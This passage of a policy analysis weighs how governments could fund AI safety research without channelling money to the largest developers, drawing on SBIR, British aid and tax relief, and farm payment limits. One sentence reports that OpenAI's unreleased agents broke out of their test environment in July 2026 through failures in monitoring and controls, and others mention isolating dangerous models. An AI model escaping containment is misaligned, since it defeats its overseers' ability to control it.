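The government also had more bargaining power over chip makers than it would have over AI developers. Fisher put the office's share of the total investment at 5 to 15 percent, and the tax credit added much more. A $50 million safety grant would be a tiny part of a frontier developer's budget, so the developer could refuse any condition it disliked. The CHIPS Act had to pay the largest chip makers because almost nobody else could make the chips it was meant to secure. Universities and small non-profits can do a lot of safety research,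 so a safety programme that gave four companies 83 percent of its money would be much harder to justify.

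## Which rules have kept subsidies from going mainly to large firms?

Unlike the CHIPS Act, many subsidy programmes pay for work that small firms can do. To steer money away from the largest firms, governments have reserved part of a budget for small firms, excluded firms above a certain size, paid small firms at a higher rate, and limited what any one recipient can collect. The evidence is strongest for small early grants and better tax rates for small firms. Payment limits have the weakest record, because a large business can split itself into several small ones on paper.

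### How help for established firms can hold back better ones

Subsidies to established firms can slow innovation even when the firms spend the money as promised. *Innovation, Reallocation, and Growth* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2018) models an economy with a fixed number of skilled workers, whom firms need both for research and for overheads such as management. The model divides firms into a more innovative group and a less innovative one. Most new firms start in the more innovative group, but each year about a fifth of that group permanently become less innovative. A firm that innovates takes over a product from its previous maker, and a firm drops any product that no longer covers its overheads.

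If the government subsidises overheads, weaker firms keep products they would have dropped, along with the skilled people who manage them. A research subsidy moves people into research, but weaker firms also use it to hire, which raises skilled workers' pay at every firm. New firms that get no subsidy then do less research.

To estimate these effects, Acemoglu and colleagues used census records, research surveys and patents for 9,835 American manufacturers between 1987 and 1997. These firms carried out 98 percent of the country's industrial research. The researchers estimated eight quantities in the model, such as how often stronger firms become weaker, by choosing the values that best reproduced 18 facts about real firms, including how fast small young firms grew and how often large old ones closed. In the resulting model economy, the weaker group makes about 90 percent of all products.

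The published results differ a lot from those in the 2013 working paper by Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, which many people still cite. The table shows how a subsidy worth 1 percent of GDP changes welfare, measured as an equivalent change in everyone's consumption.

| What the government subsidises | 2013 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Research by established firms | −0.14% | +0.63% |
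| Overheads of established firms | −0.18% | −0.20% |
| Entry by new firms | +0.15% | −1.64% |

Comparing the two models suggests why two of the three signs changed. New firms produced 58 percent of productivity growth in the 2013 version, so a policy that discouraged them did real damage. In the 2018 version, they account for only about 3 percent of innovations, and discouraging them does little harm. Spending 1 percent of GDP on such a small activity also means a subsidy rate of 65 percent, compared with 5 percent in the earlier model, and much of that money is wasted. A 2017 revision by Acemoglu and colleagues has the same working-paper number as the 2013 version, so citations of that number can refer to either set of results.

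In both the 2013 and 2018 versions of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend taxing established firms' overheads, which pushes the weakest to close and frees their skilled staff. The estimated gain fell from almost 5 percent of consumption in the first version to 1.4 percent in the second. Even that gain almost vanished when they assumed firms could use less-skilled workers for part of the overhead work, and the best tax fell from about 70 percent of overhead costs to 9 percent.

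Subsidising education did far more, raising welfare by 11 percent, because it increased the number of skilled people. Real economies already subsidise education heavily, so they would gain less, but the result adds to the case for training new safety researchers.

The problem in the model is weak innovators rather than large firms as such, but a government can't see which firms are weak innovators. Officials can measure size instead, and how useful that is depends on how well size predicts what a firm would do with the money.

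### Reserved budgets

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) requires 11 federal agencies to reserve 3.2 percent of the research money they give to outside organisations for firms with fewer than 500 employees. SBIR and a related programme have invested more than $81 billion in over 34,000 small businesses since 1982, according to the Small Business Administration's *Administrator Loeffler Applauds SBIR-STTR Reauthorization* (2026). The reserve guarantees small firms a share, but other organisations can still receive the remaining 96.8 percent.

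The economist Sabrina Howell studied the effects of the reserved money at the Department of Energy. Firms there first apply for a grant of up to $150,000 to test an idea, and winners can then apply for up to $1 million more. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, and a separate office decides the number. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser are therefore much alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the grant. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

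*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) found that the first grant nearly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent, and raised its chance of having any revenue from 52 to 63 percent. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) used data on more than 4,500 applicants from 1995 to 2013. It found that winners had about 19 percent more employees than they would have had otherwise and produced about 2.5 times as many patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The patent estimate depends on the statistical method, and a simpler one put the effect at about 30 percent.

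These gains came mostly from young firms. Howell found no significant effect on patents among firms ten or more years old. The second, larger grant produced far fewer patents per dollar and had no detectable effect on jobs or revenue. Howell therefore recommended moving money from second grants to more first grants, and from regular winners to first-time applicants.

Some regular winners, which critics call "SBIR mills", had made a business of applying. Seven companies each submitted more than 50 applications to the two energy offices that Howell studied. They met the size limit, so they broke no rule, but each earlier award reduced the next one's effect on patents by about 20 percent. In a later summary, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell adds that grants to larger firms with many awards seemed to replace private investment.

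Congress responded in April 2026, when it renewed SBIR after a six-month lapse. From the 2027 fiscal year, agencies must limit how many proposals each firm can submit, according to Mondaq's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The same law created awards of up to $30 million for firms that have already won SBIR money and can raise an equal sum elsewhere. This goes against Howell's advice and favours small firms with rich investors. But the $30 million ceiling applies to a firm and its affiliates combined, according to Mondaq's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities And Obligations To Consider*, so related companies can't each collect the full amount.

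The programme's rules may also have driven away good applicants. To apply for the second energy grant, a firm could not be more than half owned by investors or have changed its business strategy. Almost 40 percent of first-stage winners did not apply, and a disproportionate number of them had venture capital. Howell thinks the rules caused this. If so, a test meant to protect small independent firms left the second stage with weaker applicants.

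How an agency words its call for proposals can matter as much as who may apply. In 2018 the US Air Force began running Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) competitions in which firms could propose anything they thought it needed. It also kept its usual narrow competitions, such as a call for a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. Howell and three colleagues compared winners and losers in both types. The open competitions drew more firms without earlier defence contracts, and winning one increased patents, venture capital and the chance that the military adopted the technology. Winning a narrow competition had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes.

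Small firms also seem to need money more than recognition. Santoleri et al. studied a European grant scheme modelled on SBIR and found that grants helped firms, while a "quality stamp" awarded without funding did not. This suggests that governments can't count on a safety certificate alone to bring investors to a small AI company.

### Regional aid and the firms that did not expand

Most regional aid in Europe goes to large firms because they are good at winning subsidies, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. Britain's main scheme for many years was Regional Selective Assistance, which paid up to 35 percent of the cost of projects, mostly in manufacturing, in poorer areas. Applicants had to show that they would not make the investment without help, as What Works Growth's *How to evaluate case study* describes.

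Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, estimated the effects of aid using changes in the European rules that determined which areas could receive it. Aid goes to places that are already struggling, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. The rule changes avoided this problem because they shifted the amount of aid an area could get for reasons unrelated to how its own firms were doing at the time. Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing jobs by 10 percent and reduced unemployment.

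All of the increase came from small firms, while large companies took the subsidies without increasing their activity. An earlier version, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues' *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, found no effect at firms with more than about 150 employees. Large applicants had promised that their projects depended on the money, but on average the promise seems to have been a poor guide to whether they did. A cap on firm size would have saved the money given to large firms without losing jobs. It would not have made firms more efficient, since the scheme had no effect on productivity at firms of any size.

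Evidence from Italy complicates the case for a cap. Cingano, Palomba and colleagues (2025) studied investment subsidies that officials awarded by score, comparing firms on either side of the cutoff. In an earlier version, they found that employment grew faster in smaller firms but that larger ones created more jobs per euro. Both can be true because a small percentage increase in a large workforce can add many jobs. A government that wants the most jobs for its money might therefore fund large firms in Italy but exclude them in Britain.

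The Italian scores combined fixed criteria with the preferences of local politicians. Cingano and colleagues estimated that dropping those preferences would have cut the cost per job by 9 percent, while relying on them alone would have raised it by 55 percent. If large firms are better at lobbying, fixed criteria can protect small applicants even when they don't refer to firm size.

### Higher rates for smaller firms

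A government can subsidise large firms at a lower rate instead of excluding them. Britain did this in the 2000s with tax relief for research. From August 2008, small and medium-sized firms could deduct an extra 75 percent of their research spending from taxable profits, and large firms an extra 30 percent. With profits taxed at 28 percent, this saved a smaller firm 21 pence per pound of research and a large one about 8 pence. Only smaller firms could claim cash instead if they made a loss.

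The government also raised the limits for counting as a smaller firm, from 249 to 499 employees and from €43 million to €86 million in assets. No other programme used the new limits, so firms just below and just above them differed mainly in their tax relief. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared firms on either side of the new asset limit. The higher rate of relief raised patenting by about 76 percent, from a low base of 0.066 patents per firm. The effect lasted up to seven years and spread to other firms working on similar technology.

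Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculated that between 2006 and 2011 the whole scheme produced about $2 of private research for every $1 of public money. Firms that probably had trouble raising finance responded most strongly. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also cite studies which found that other subsidies in the United States, Spain, Israel, Italy and Ireland had larger effects in smaller firms.

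Firms had little chance to manipulate their size in this study, because it sorted them by their 2007 accounts, before the change took effect. They did not cluster just below the new limits beforehand. The rules also made manipulation harder, because a firm's status changed only after two consecutive years on the other side of a limit. The size test took account of ownership, so a large group could not simply do its research through a small subsidiary.

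It is easier for a firm to relabel existing activities as research than to shrink to qualify for a small-firm rate. A study of Chinese tax incentives that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite found that about 30 percent of the extra research was relabelled activity. A better rate for small firms gives them more reason to relabel, since each relabelled pound saves them more tax.

A sharp limit can also penalise growth. At the British rates, a firm that spent £10 million a year on research would lose about £1.3 million in annual relief by becoming "large". Norway avoided part of this problem in 2002 by tying eligibility to research spending instead of firm size. Firms that had been spending less than 4 million kroner increased their research by 35 to 72 percent, according to estimates cited by Galaasen. But a large company with a small research budget could qualify as easily as a start-up.

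### Payment limits and divided farms

The Agricultural Act of 1970 set the first per-person limit on American farm subsidies, at $55,000 per crop. Large farms responded by splitting into several businesses so that relatives, partners or companies could each claim separately. In the 1980s, people called the most elaborate arrangements "Mississippi Christmas trees", after the shape of their ownership charts.

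Suppose a farm qualifies for $500,000 and the limit is $50,000 a person. The farm receives $50,000 with one owner but the full $500,000 with ten eligible partners, even if the same people work the same land with the same machines.

Congress has tightened the rules on farm payments several times. In 1987 it required recipients to be "actively engaged in farming" and limited each person to collecting through three businesses. A farmer could still double the limit by taking a full payment directly and half payments through two companies. In 2008 Congress replaced the three-business rule with direct attribution, which traces payments through companies to their owners. This stopped one person from collecting several times, but a partnership could still collect more by adding members.

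Later laws made that easier. In 2018 Congress added first cousins, nieces and nephews to the relatives who can qualify as part of a family farm. In 2025 it raised the main limit from $125,000 to $155,000 and let some companies multiply it by their number of owners, as partnerships already could.

Farm payment limits do reduce subsidies to a large farm with a single owner. But they probably fall hardest on families who lack the relatives or a good lawyer to split the farm into several businesses, which is a poor way to decide who gets less. Splitting a business also adds legal fees and paperwork without producing more crops. Payment limits also don't direct money to the farms that would use it best.

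### Small AI companies with very large backers

Studies of American grants, British regional aid and British tax relief used different methods, but all suggest that money achieves more when the recipient could not have found it elsewhere. This is the finding most likely to hold for AI. It should apply to university groups, non-profits and independent start-ups that want to study AI safety but can't afford the computing. However, the studies measured patents, jobs and revenue, which would not show whether AI had become safer.

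The finding that large firms took aid without doing more probably also applies to frontier AI, because a large developer can move its own safety budget to other uses. The British scheme asked applicants to prove that they needed the money, but this did not prevent the problem.

Staff numbers are a bad measure of size in AI. A start-up could have 40 employees, no sales and a $2 billion computing deal with a cloud company that owns 20 percent of its shares. It would meet SBIR's limit of 500 employees, but it isn't short of money, so a grant would probably change its plans as little as grants changed the plans of the large British manufacturers. An ownership test would catch a subsidiary of the cloud company but could miss this start-up, because much of its dependence on the cloud company comes from the computing contract rather than the shares.

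A small firm may also lose its independence. Howell found that the energy grants made firms more likely to be bought or to go public. That looks like success in energy, but the buyer of an AI firm might be one of the largest developers, which would then own research that the public had paid for under a rule meant to help its rivals.

A frontier developer would find it harder than a farm to divide its business when training a model, because training needs a very large cluster of connected chips. It could do this much more easily for research grants, by setting up a separate company or non-profit to apply for each one. Officials would need to trace control as well as ownership.

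The model by Acemoglu and colleagues is a less reliable guide to the largest AI developers. Its point about scarce skilled workers probably applies to safety research. But it describes manufacturers in the 1980s and 1990s, many of which had grown large and then become less innovative, while the leading AI developers are mostly young and still improving quickly. It also counts faster innovation as a benefit and leaves out accidents. If more capable AI is also more dangerous, a policy that speeds up the best innovators could raise growth and still leave people worse off.

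Howell's evidence on investor ownership is the hardest to apply. A strict limit on such ownership would exclude start-ups that a large developer controls, but it could also exclude capable independent firms that have raised money, as seems to have happened in energy. That loss may matter less for safety work, because start-ups with many investors often need public grants least, unless those investors refuse to pay for safety.

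## How can a scheme fund safety work without favouring the largest developers?

A government can keep safety money in its own budget, spend most of it on researchers outside the largest developers, and pay those developers only for extra work whose results others can use. A tax credit on all safety spending favours the largest developers, because it pays each organisation in proportion to what it already spends.

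### Three designs with the same starting point

In a hypothetical country, the largest developers plan to spend $3 billion on safety next year, and everyone else plans to spend $0.3 billion. The government offers a 30 percent credit on all safety spending and pays it in cash to organisations that owe no tax. Even if no one spends more than planned, the credit costs $990 million, and the largest developers get $900 million of that, or 91 percent.

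The return to taxpayers depends on how organisations respond to the credit. Suppose the largest developers raise their safety spending by 10 percent ($300 million), and the others, which have less money to spare, raise theirs by 20 percent ($60 million). Suppose also that a fifth of the extra spending goes to chip makers, cloud companies and existing researchers through higher prices and pay. The extra work is worth $288 million at the old prices. The credit's cost to taxpayers rises to $1,098 million, because it covers the new spending too. The largest developers receive $990 million and spend $300 million more on safety, which leaves them $690 million for other things, including more capable models.

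A credit on increases pays the same 30 percent, but only on safety spending above what each organisation had planned. Each extra dollar still earns 30 cents, so organisations should respond similarly, but the government pays only $108 million. The largest developers receive $90 million of that and add $210 million of their own.

Alternatively, the government could put $990 million into a fund for universities, non-profits and small companies that the largest developers do not control. Suppose 80 percent of the grants add to existing spending, and the rest replaces money from charities and universities. Prices and pay should rise more in this case, because the fund is more than three times the independent field's existing budget. If these increases absorb 40 percent of the extra spending, the fund buys $475 million of extra work.

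| | Credit on all spending | Credit on increases | Independent fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cost | $1,098 million | $108 million | $990 million |
| Paid to the largest developers | $990 million | $90 million | Nothing directly |
| Extra safety work | $288 million | $288 million | $475 million |
| Extra work outside the largest developers | $48 million | $48 million | $475 million |
| Public cost per dollar of extra work | $3.81 | $0.38 | $2.08 |

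Whether the fund or the full credit is better value depends mostly on how much the largest developers raise their safety spending. If they raised it by 22 percent instead of 10, the two would be equally good value. If they didn't raise it at all, much as large British manufacturers took regional aid without expanding, each dollar of extra safety work would cost $21 under the full credit. The fund has more room for error. It would do as badly as the full credit does in the table only if higher prices and pay absorbed about two-thirds of the extra spending.

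The credit on increases would cost about $108 million, so the government could also put $882 million into the independent fund and spend $990 million in all. On the same assumptions, the two together would add about $710 million of safety work, or somewhat less if they competed for the same researchers. Work that the fund has already paid for should not qualify for the credit.

### Setting the baseline

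A credit on increases is cheap only if the baseline is close to what each organisation had planned to spend. If officials used the previous year's figures instead ($2 billion for the largest developers and $0.2 billion for everyone else), the same extra work would cost $438 million, about four times as much.

If the baseline rises every year, a developer that spends an extra $100 million this year earns $30 million in credit but can lose $30 million next year because it has to beat a higher baseline. The US research tax credit, which also pays only for spending above a base amount, originally had this weakness because the base was the average of the previous three years' spending. Fixing the baseline for several years avoids this, but in an industry growing as fast as AI, the baseline soon goes out of date.

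A new company has a baseline of zero, so the credit would cover all its safety spending. That helps newcomers, but a large developer could get the same treatment by moving its safety team into a new subsidiary. A new company's baseline should therefore include past safety spending by its parent company and on any team it takes over.

### Money for independent researchers

The fund should be separate from programmes with other goals. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) suggests that US agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance (checking that AI systems are reliable). That share of the $655 million NSF requested for AI in 2027 would be $33 million to $66 million. However, a later government can easily find and cut a separate budget.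 Kraprayoon wants Congress to create and fund a named fellowship, partly so that it would survive changes of staff.

The fellowship would cost about $40 million a year, including grants. Doctoral students and recent graduates would get money, computing power and time in government laboratories. Other researchers would spend a fixed term awarding small, fast grants for AI security and reliability. Fast grants take less effort to apply for, which matters most to small groups. But reviewers have less time to spot other work relabelled as safety work, and because the field is so small, they will often know the applicants.

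In the specialities with the fewest researchers, funders should train more people before making large grants. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reported in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical ways to verify how AI companies and countries use their chips, and called even that count optimistic. A $10 million programme would come to $200,000 for each of them. Without new people, much of the money would go to higher pay.

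IFP proposes two kinds of prize for this field. The simpler kind pays whoever solves a published problem, which is hard on small groups with no other income. The more ambitious kind would give selected teams a research budget and a small cluster of chips. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use the chips, and organisers would pay them for breaking the agreements undetected or for catching others doing so. This suits small groups better, although AI companies could also enter. If the aim is to build independent research, the organisers would need to reserve places for teams without a large backer.

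A government can also promise to buy a tool before it exists if it meets a stated standard. IFP suggested such commitments for interpretability in its 2025 advice to the White House. Like prizes, these commitments work only where officials can describe the result they want.

### Buying the computing power

Public ownership gives a government the most control over who uses its chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed government-owned data centres in which outside scientists could study the inner workings of large models. Some sites would be disconnected from outside networks so that dangerous models could not escape. The essay presented public facilities partly as a hedge against corporate power.

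It also called for the government to train models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, so that researchers could learn about their dangers early. But this would also create the dangerous models sooner. A safety scheme could include the research facilities without the giant training runs.

An ordinary research budget could pay for smaller facilities. IFP reports that one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for developing verification tools perhaps tens of millions. IFP proposes asking AI and cloud companies to donate the equipment. A government with $990 million could buy it instead, so that donors don't decide what researchers use.

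When a government rents compute instead, it can let researchers choose among suppliers. The closest current example is National Compute, a platform within the Genesis Mission. According to an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), it offers researchers $100 million in credits and combines laboratory clusters with cloud providers that use Nvidia, AMD and Google chips. Researchers can buy only what a task needs or reserve a large block. At $10 per chip-hour, the credits would run about 1,140 chips for a year.

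Having several suppliers makes researchers less dependent on any one company, but it doesn't keep public money away from the largest developers. If half of the hypothetical fund went on compute, and half of that went to cloud companies that also train frontier models, those companies would receive about $248 million in revenue. A fund could favour suppliers that don't train frontier models, and pay for engineers to help researchers move their software between different makers' chips.

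Price terms would help too. The government's contracts could require cloud companies to charge researchers no more than they charge bulk customers, and to promise a number of chip-hours instead of a sum of money. The companies would then bear the risk of rising chip rental prices, so they would probably ask for a higher price at the start, and some might refuse to take part while chips were scarce.

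A cheaper option in IFP's 2025 advice is for NAIRR to run American open models and let researchers use them for free. One shared service could support many small groups at a lower cost per group, but it would not help with dangers that appear only in unreleased frontier models.

### Conditions on companies that accept support

Access to those models should be a condition of any substantial public support to their makers. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium in which companies contribute model access and computing credits in return for early access to results and help from government-funded researchers "working on their deployment challenges". Those challenges could easily include problems the companies would have paid to solve themselves.

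The proposed terms are also generous to the consortium's members, which would keep full rights to use the results commercially. The government could use the results for its own purposes, but competitors outside the consortium would have no guaranteed access. Kraprayoon's alternative is a patent pool, in which companies could use all the patented technologies under one agreement. If a government paid for the research, it could require the pool to admit companies outside the consortium at a price a small company could afford.

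A government has little bargaining power if it offers a frontier developer only a modest safety grant. IFP's 2025 advice suggests a bigger bargain through "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and companies would have to protect their technology against foreign state hackers. A government could add a requirement to give outside researchers access. But the zones are for clusters of at least five gigawatts, which only the richest companies could use, so creating them would probably strengthen those companies far more than a safety grant would. The bargain makes sense only if the government has already decided to build the zones for other reasons.

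Officials need to settle such conditions early. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of how US agencies shape the use of AI through grants, notes that the agencies can rarely add rules once funding begins. A condition that names particular models will soon be out of date, so it would be better to require access to whatever models the developer is using internally.

Grants should normally require recipients to publish their findings, except those that would help someone cause serious harm, such as a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed. IFP's 2026 report similarly recommends that companies voluntarily publish most information about how they use AI in their own research, since rivals probably know the general techniques already. It would allow them to withhold details of major breakthroughs.

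A developer can abuse any exception by describing an embarrassing or valuable finding as dangerous. A government institute such as AISI or CAISI could instead decide whether a finding is dangerous, set a date for reviewing that decision, and privately warn other developers if their models have the same flaw. It would need enough expert staff to decide quickly, or it could delay harmless papers.

Ownership rules prevent large companies from collecting support through small ones. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes that companies disclose their ultimate owners, and that any cap on subsidies apply to a parent company together with all its subsidiaries, affiliates and joint ventures. The proposal concerns data centres, but the same rules would suit safety grants.

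A wider test could count computing contracts and donated computing as well as shares. Excluding every applicant that fails it would go too far, because that could bar independent evaluators such as METR that accept usage credits from developers. A better scheme would make applicants disclose their large backers, cap the total that goes to groups with the same backer, and exclude only applicants that a large developer controls.

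AI Now also wants repayment to be automatic. A company that broke its conditions would return money in proportion to the breach, and one that broke them repeatedly would repay with interest and lose future support. Officials would have to use independent data to check compliance, not the company's own statements. The CHIPS Act is a partial precedent, since the government could recover up to the full award if a recipient did prohibited research with certain foreign entities.

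Automatic repayment can put smaller organisations at a disadvantage, because a demand for $5 million that a frontier developer could easily meet could close a non-profit. Recipients should therefore have to repay only for conduct they control, such as refusing promised access or spending the money on something else. Failed experiments are a normal result of research, and recipients that might have to pay for them would choose projects that are likely to succeed.

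AI Now would also ban companies from using any of their funds for share buybacks, which the CHIPS Act did not do. It cites BAE Systems, which received a $35 million CHIPS award during a buyback programme worth billions. A ban would stop a developer from passing the money to its shareholders, but not from spending it on a more capable model.

### Shares in AI companies

A government can ask for shares in return for support, so that taxpayers gain if the company does well. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* describes an option in which frontier companies that benefit from public compute, contracts or energy support would give the government small non-voting stakes or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price). The returns could pay for more public compute.

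The US government has made 43 deals for shares or warrants since President Trump's second term began, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The deals are worth about $30 billion, and many are in chips, minerals and quantum computing. Trump has said that the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In late November he was also open to a stake in Nvidia but had not raised it with the company, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

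OpenAI itself suggested giving the government a stake in the company. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reported in July 2026 that the company was discussing a 5 percent stake, worth nearly $43 billion. Altman wanted every large American developer to put the same share into a public fund, which would probably need an act of Congress. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI would donate its shares and that households could receive the returns. None of that money would go to safety unless Congress set some aside. Selling 1 percent of the OpenAI stake each year would raise about $430 million, roughly five times the annual budget that IFP recommends for CAISI.

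Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan in June 2026. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, describes a one-time tax that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing and noted that Norway's national fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake in any public company to 10 percent.

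All these plans raise the conflict of interest that critics see in the Intel deal. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would reduce the value of a company the government partly owns. If a safety rule delayed a product and cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion, roughly 50 times the budget IFP wants for CAISI. The regulator would be under more pressure not to enforce the rule if households expected a yearly payment from the fund.

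A developer can gain from such a deal even if it gives its shares away. Mint's *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry* points out that a stake would give companies a stamp of approval from the people who regulate their models. American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* (2026) expects some customers to choose a government-backed model for political reasons and the companies to seek rules that keep newcomers out.

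American Action Forum also objects that a government with seats on the boards of several rivals would have reason to manage the industry as a whole instead of helping each company compete. This might not be entirely bad, because in the race models, less competition between frontier developers can make them safer. But a safety rule covering every developer could slow the race without giving the government a financial interest in their profits.

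Safeguards could reduce the conflict. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article, observes that Congress helped design protections against conflicts of interest when the government bought into companies during the 2008 financial crisis, and finds no such protections in the Intel deal. A fund for AI shares could have no voting rights, a low limit on its holdings, and managers outside the departments that oversee AI. In the United States, CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so if Commerce also held the shares, it would own part of the companies whose models it tests.

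Taking shares in return for funding does not suit most independent safety work, because universities and non-profits have no shares to give. It makes more sense when a government gives a frontier company large support for other reasons.

### Leaving out the companies with the most dangerous systems

Excluding the largest developers would keep public money away from companies that can pay for safety work themselves, but it could also leave out the teams closest to the most dangerous systems. When OpenAI's unreleased agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, the failures were in the company's own monitoring and controls, which a university with an open model could not have repaired.

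Several proposals include the largest developers. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted the government to compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share their plans in confidence and work together on safety. In its 2026 report, IFP proposes letting CAISI contract directly with frontier companies, for example to subsidise compute for their alignment teams, which try to make models behave as intended, or to help them adopt better monitoring. AI Now takes nearly the opposite view for data centres. It would first repeal existing tax breaks and subsidies for AI companies, and says that nobody should use its proposed conditions to justify new ones.

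The objection shows that some safety work has to happen inside the largest developers, but that doesn't mean taxpayers should pay for it. In the hypothetical country, a $50 million contract would increase the largest developers' safety spending by less than 2 percent, even if all of it went to new work. A law requiring them to monitor their internal agents could achieve more, at the companies' expense. Laws work less well for research, because legislators can't order a company to make a discovery. Laws may also put careful companies at a disadvantage if foreign rivals face no similar duty.

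A government can often fund safety work without giving the developer cash. It can pay independent researchers to work inside the company and require the company to provide models and computing as a condition of other support. IFP also wants CAISI to station staff at frontier companies. The developer would still get free expert advice. It could also try to steer visitors away from awkward questions, so the researchers would need to choose their own topics and be free to publish.

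Direct contracts are easiest to justify for work that benefits everyone but that no single developer has much reason to fund. For example, tools that let companies verify each other's use of chips could allow them to slow down together, but the first company to pay for the tools gains little until its rivals adopt them. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and charities to build these tools. If the largest developers designed the tools alone, they might choose methods that suit their own data centres and are expensive for anyone else to install.

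The government could limit direct contracts with the largest developers to perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the safety budget, and seek bids from outside groups for any work that doesn't have to happen inside a developer. It could also hold back a developer's last payment until an organisation with no ties to that developer had successfully used the method it published.
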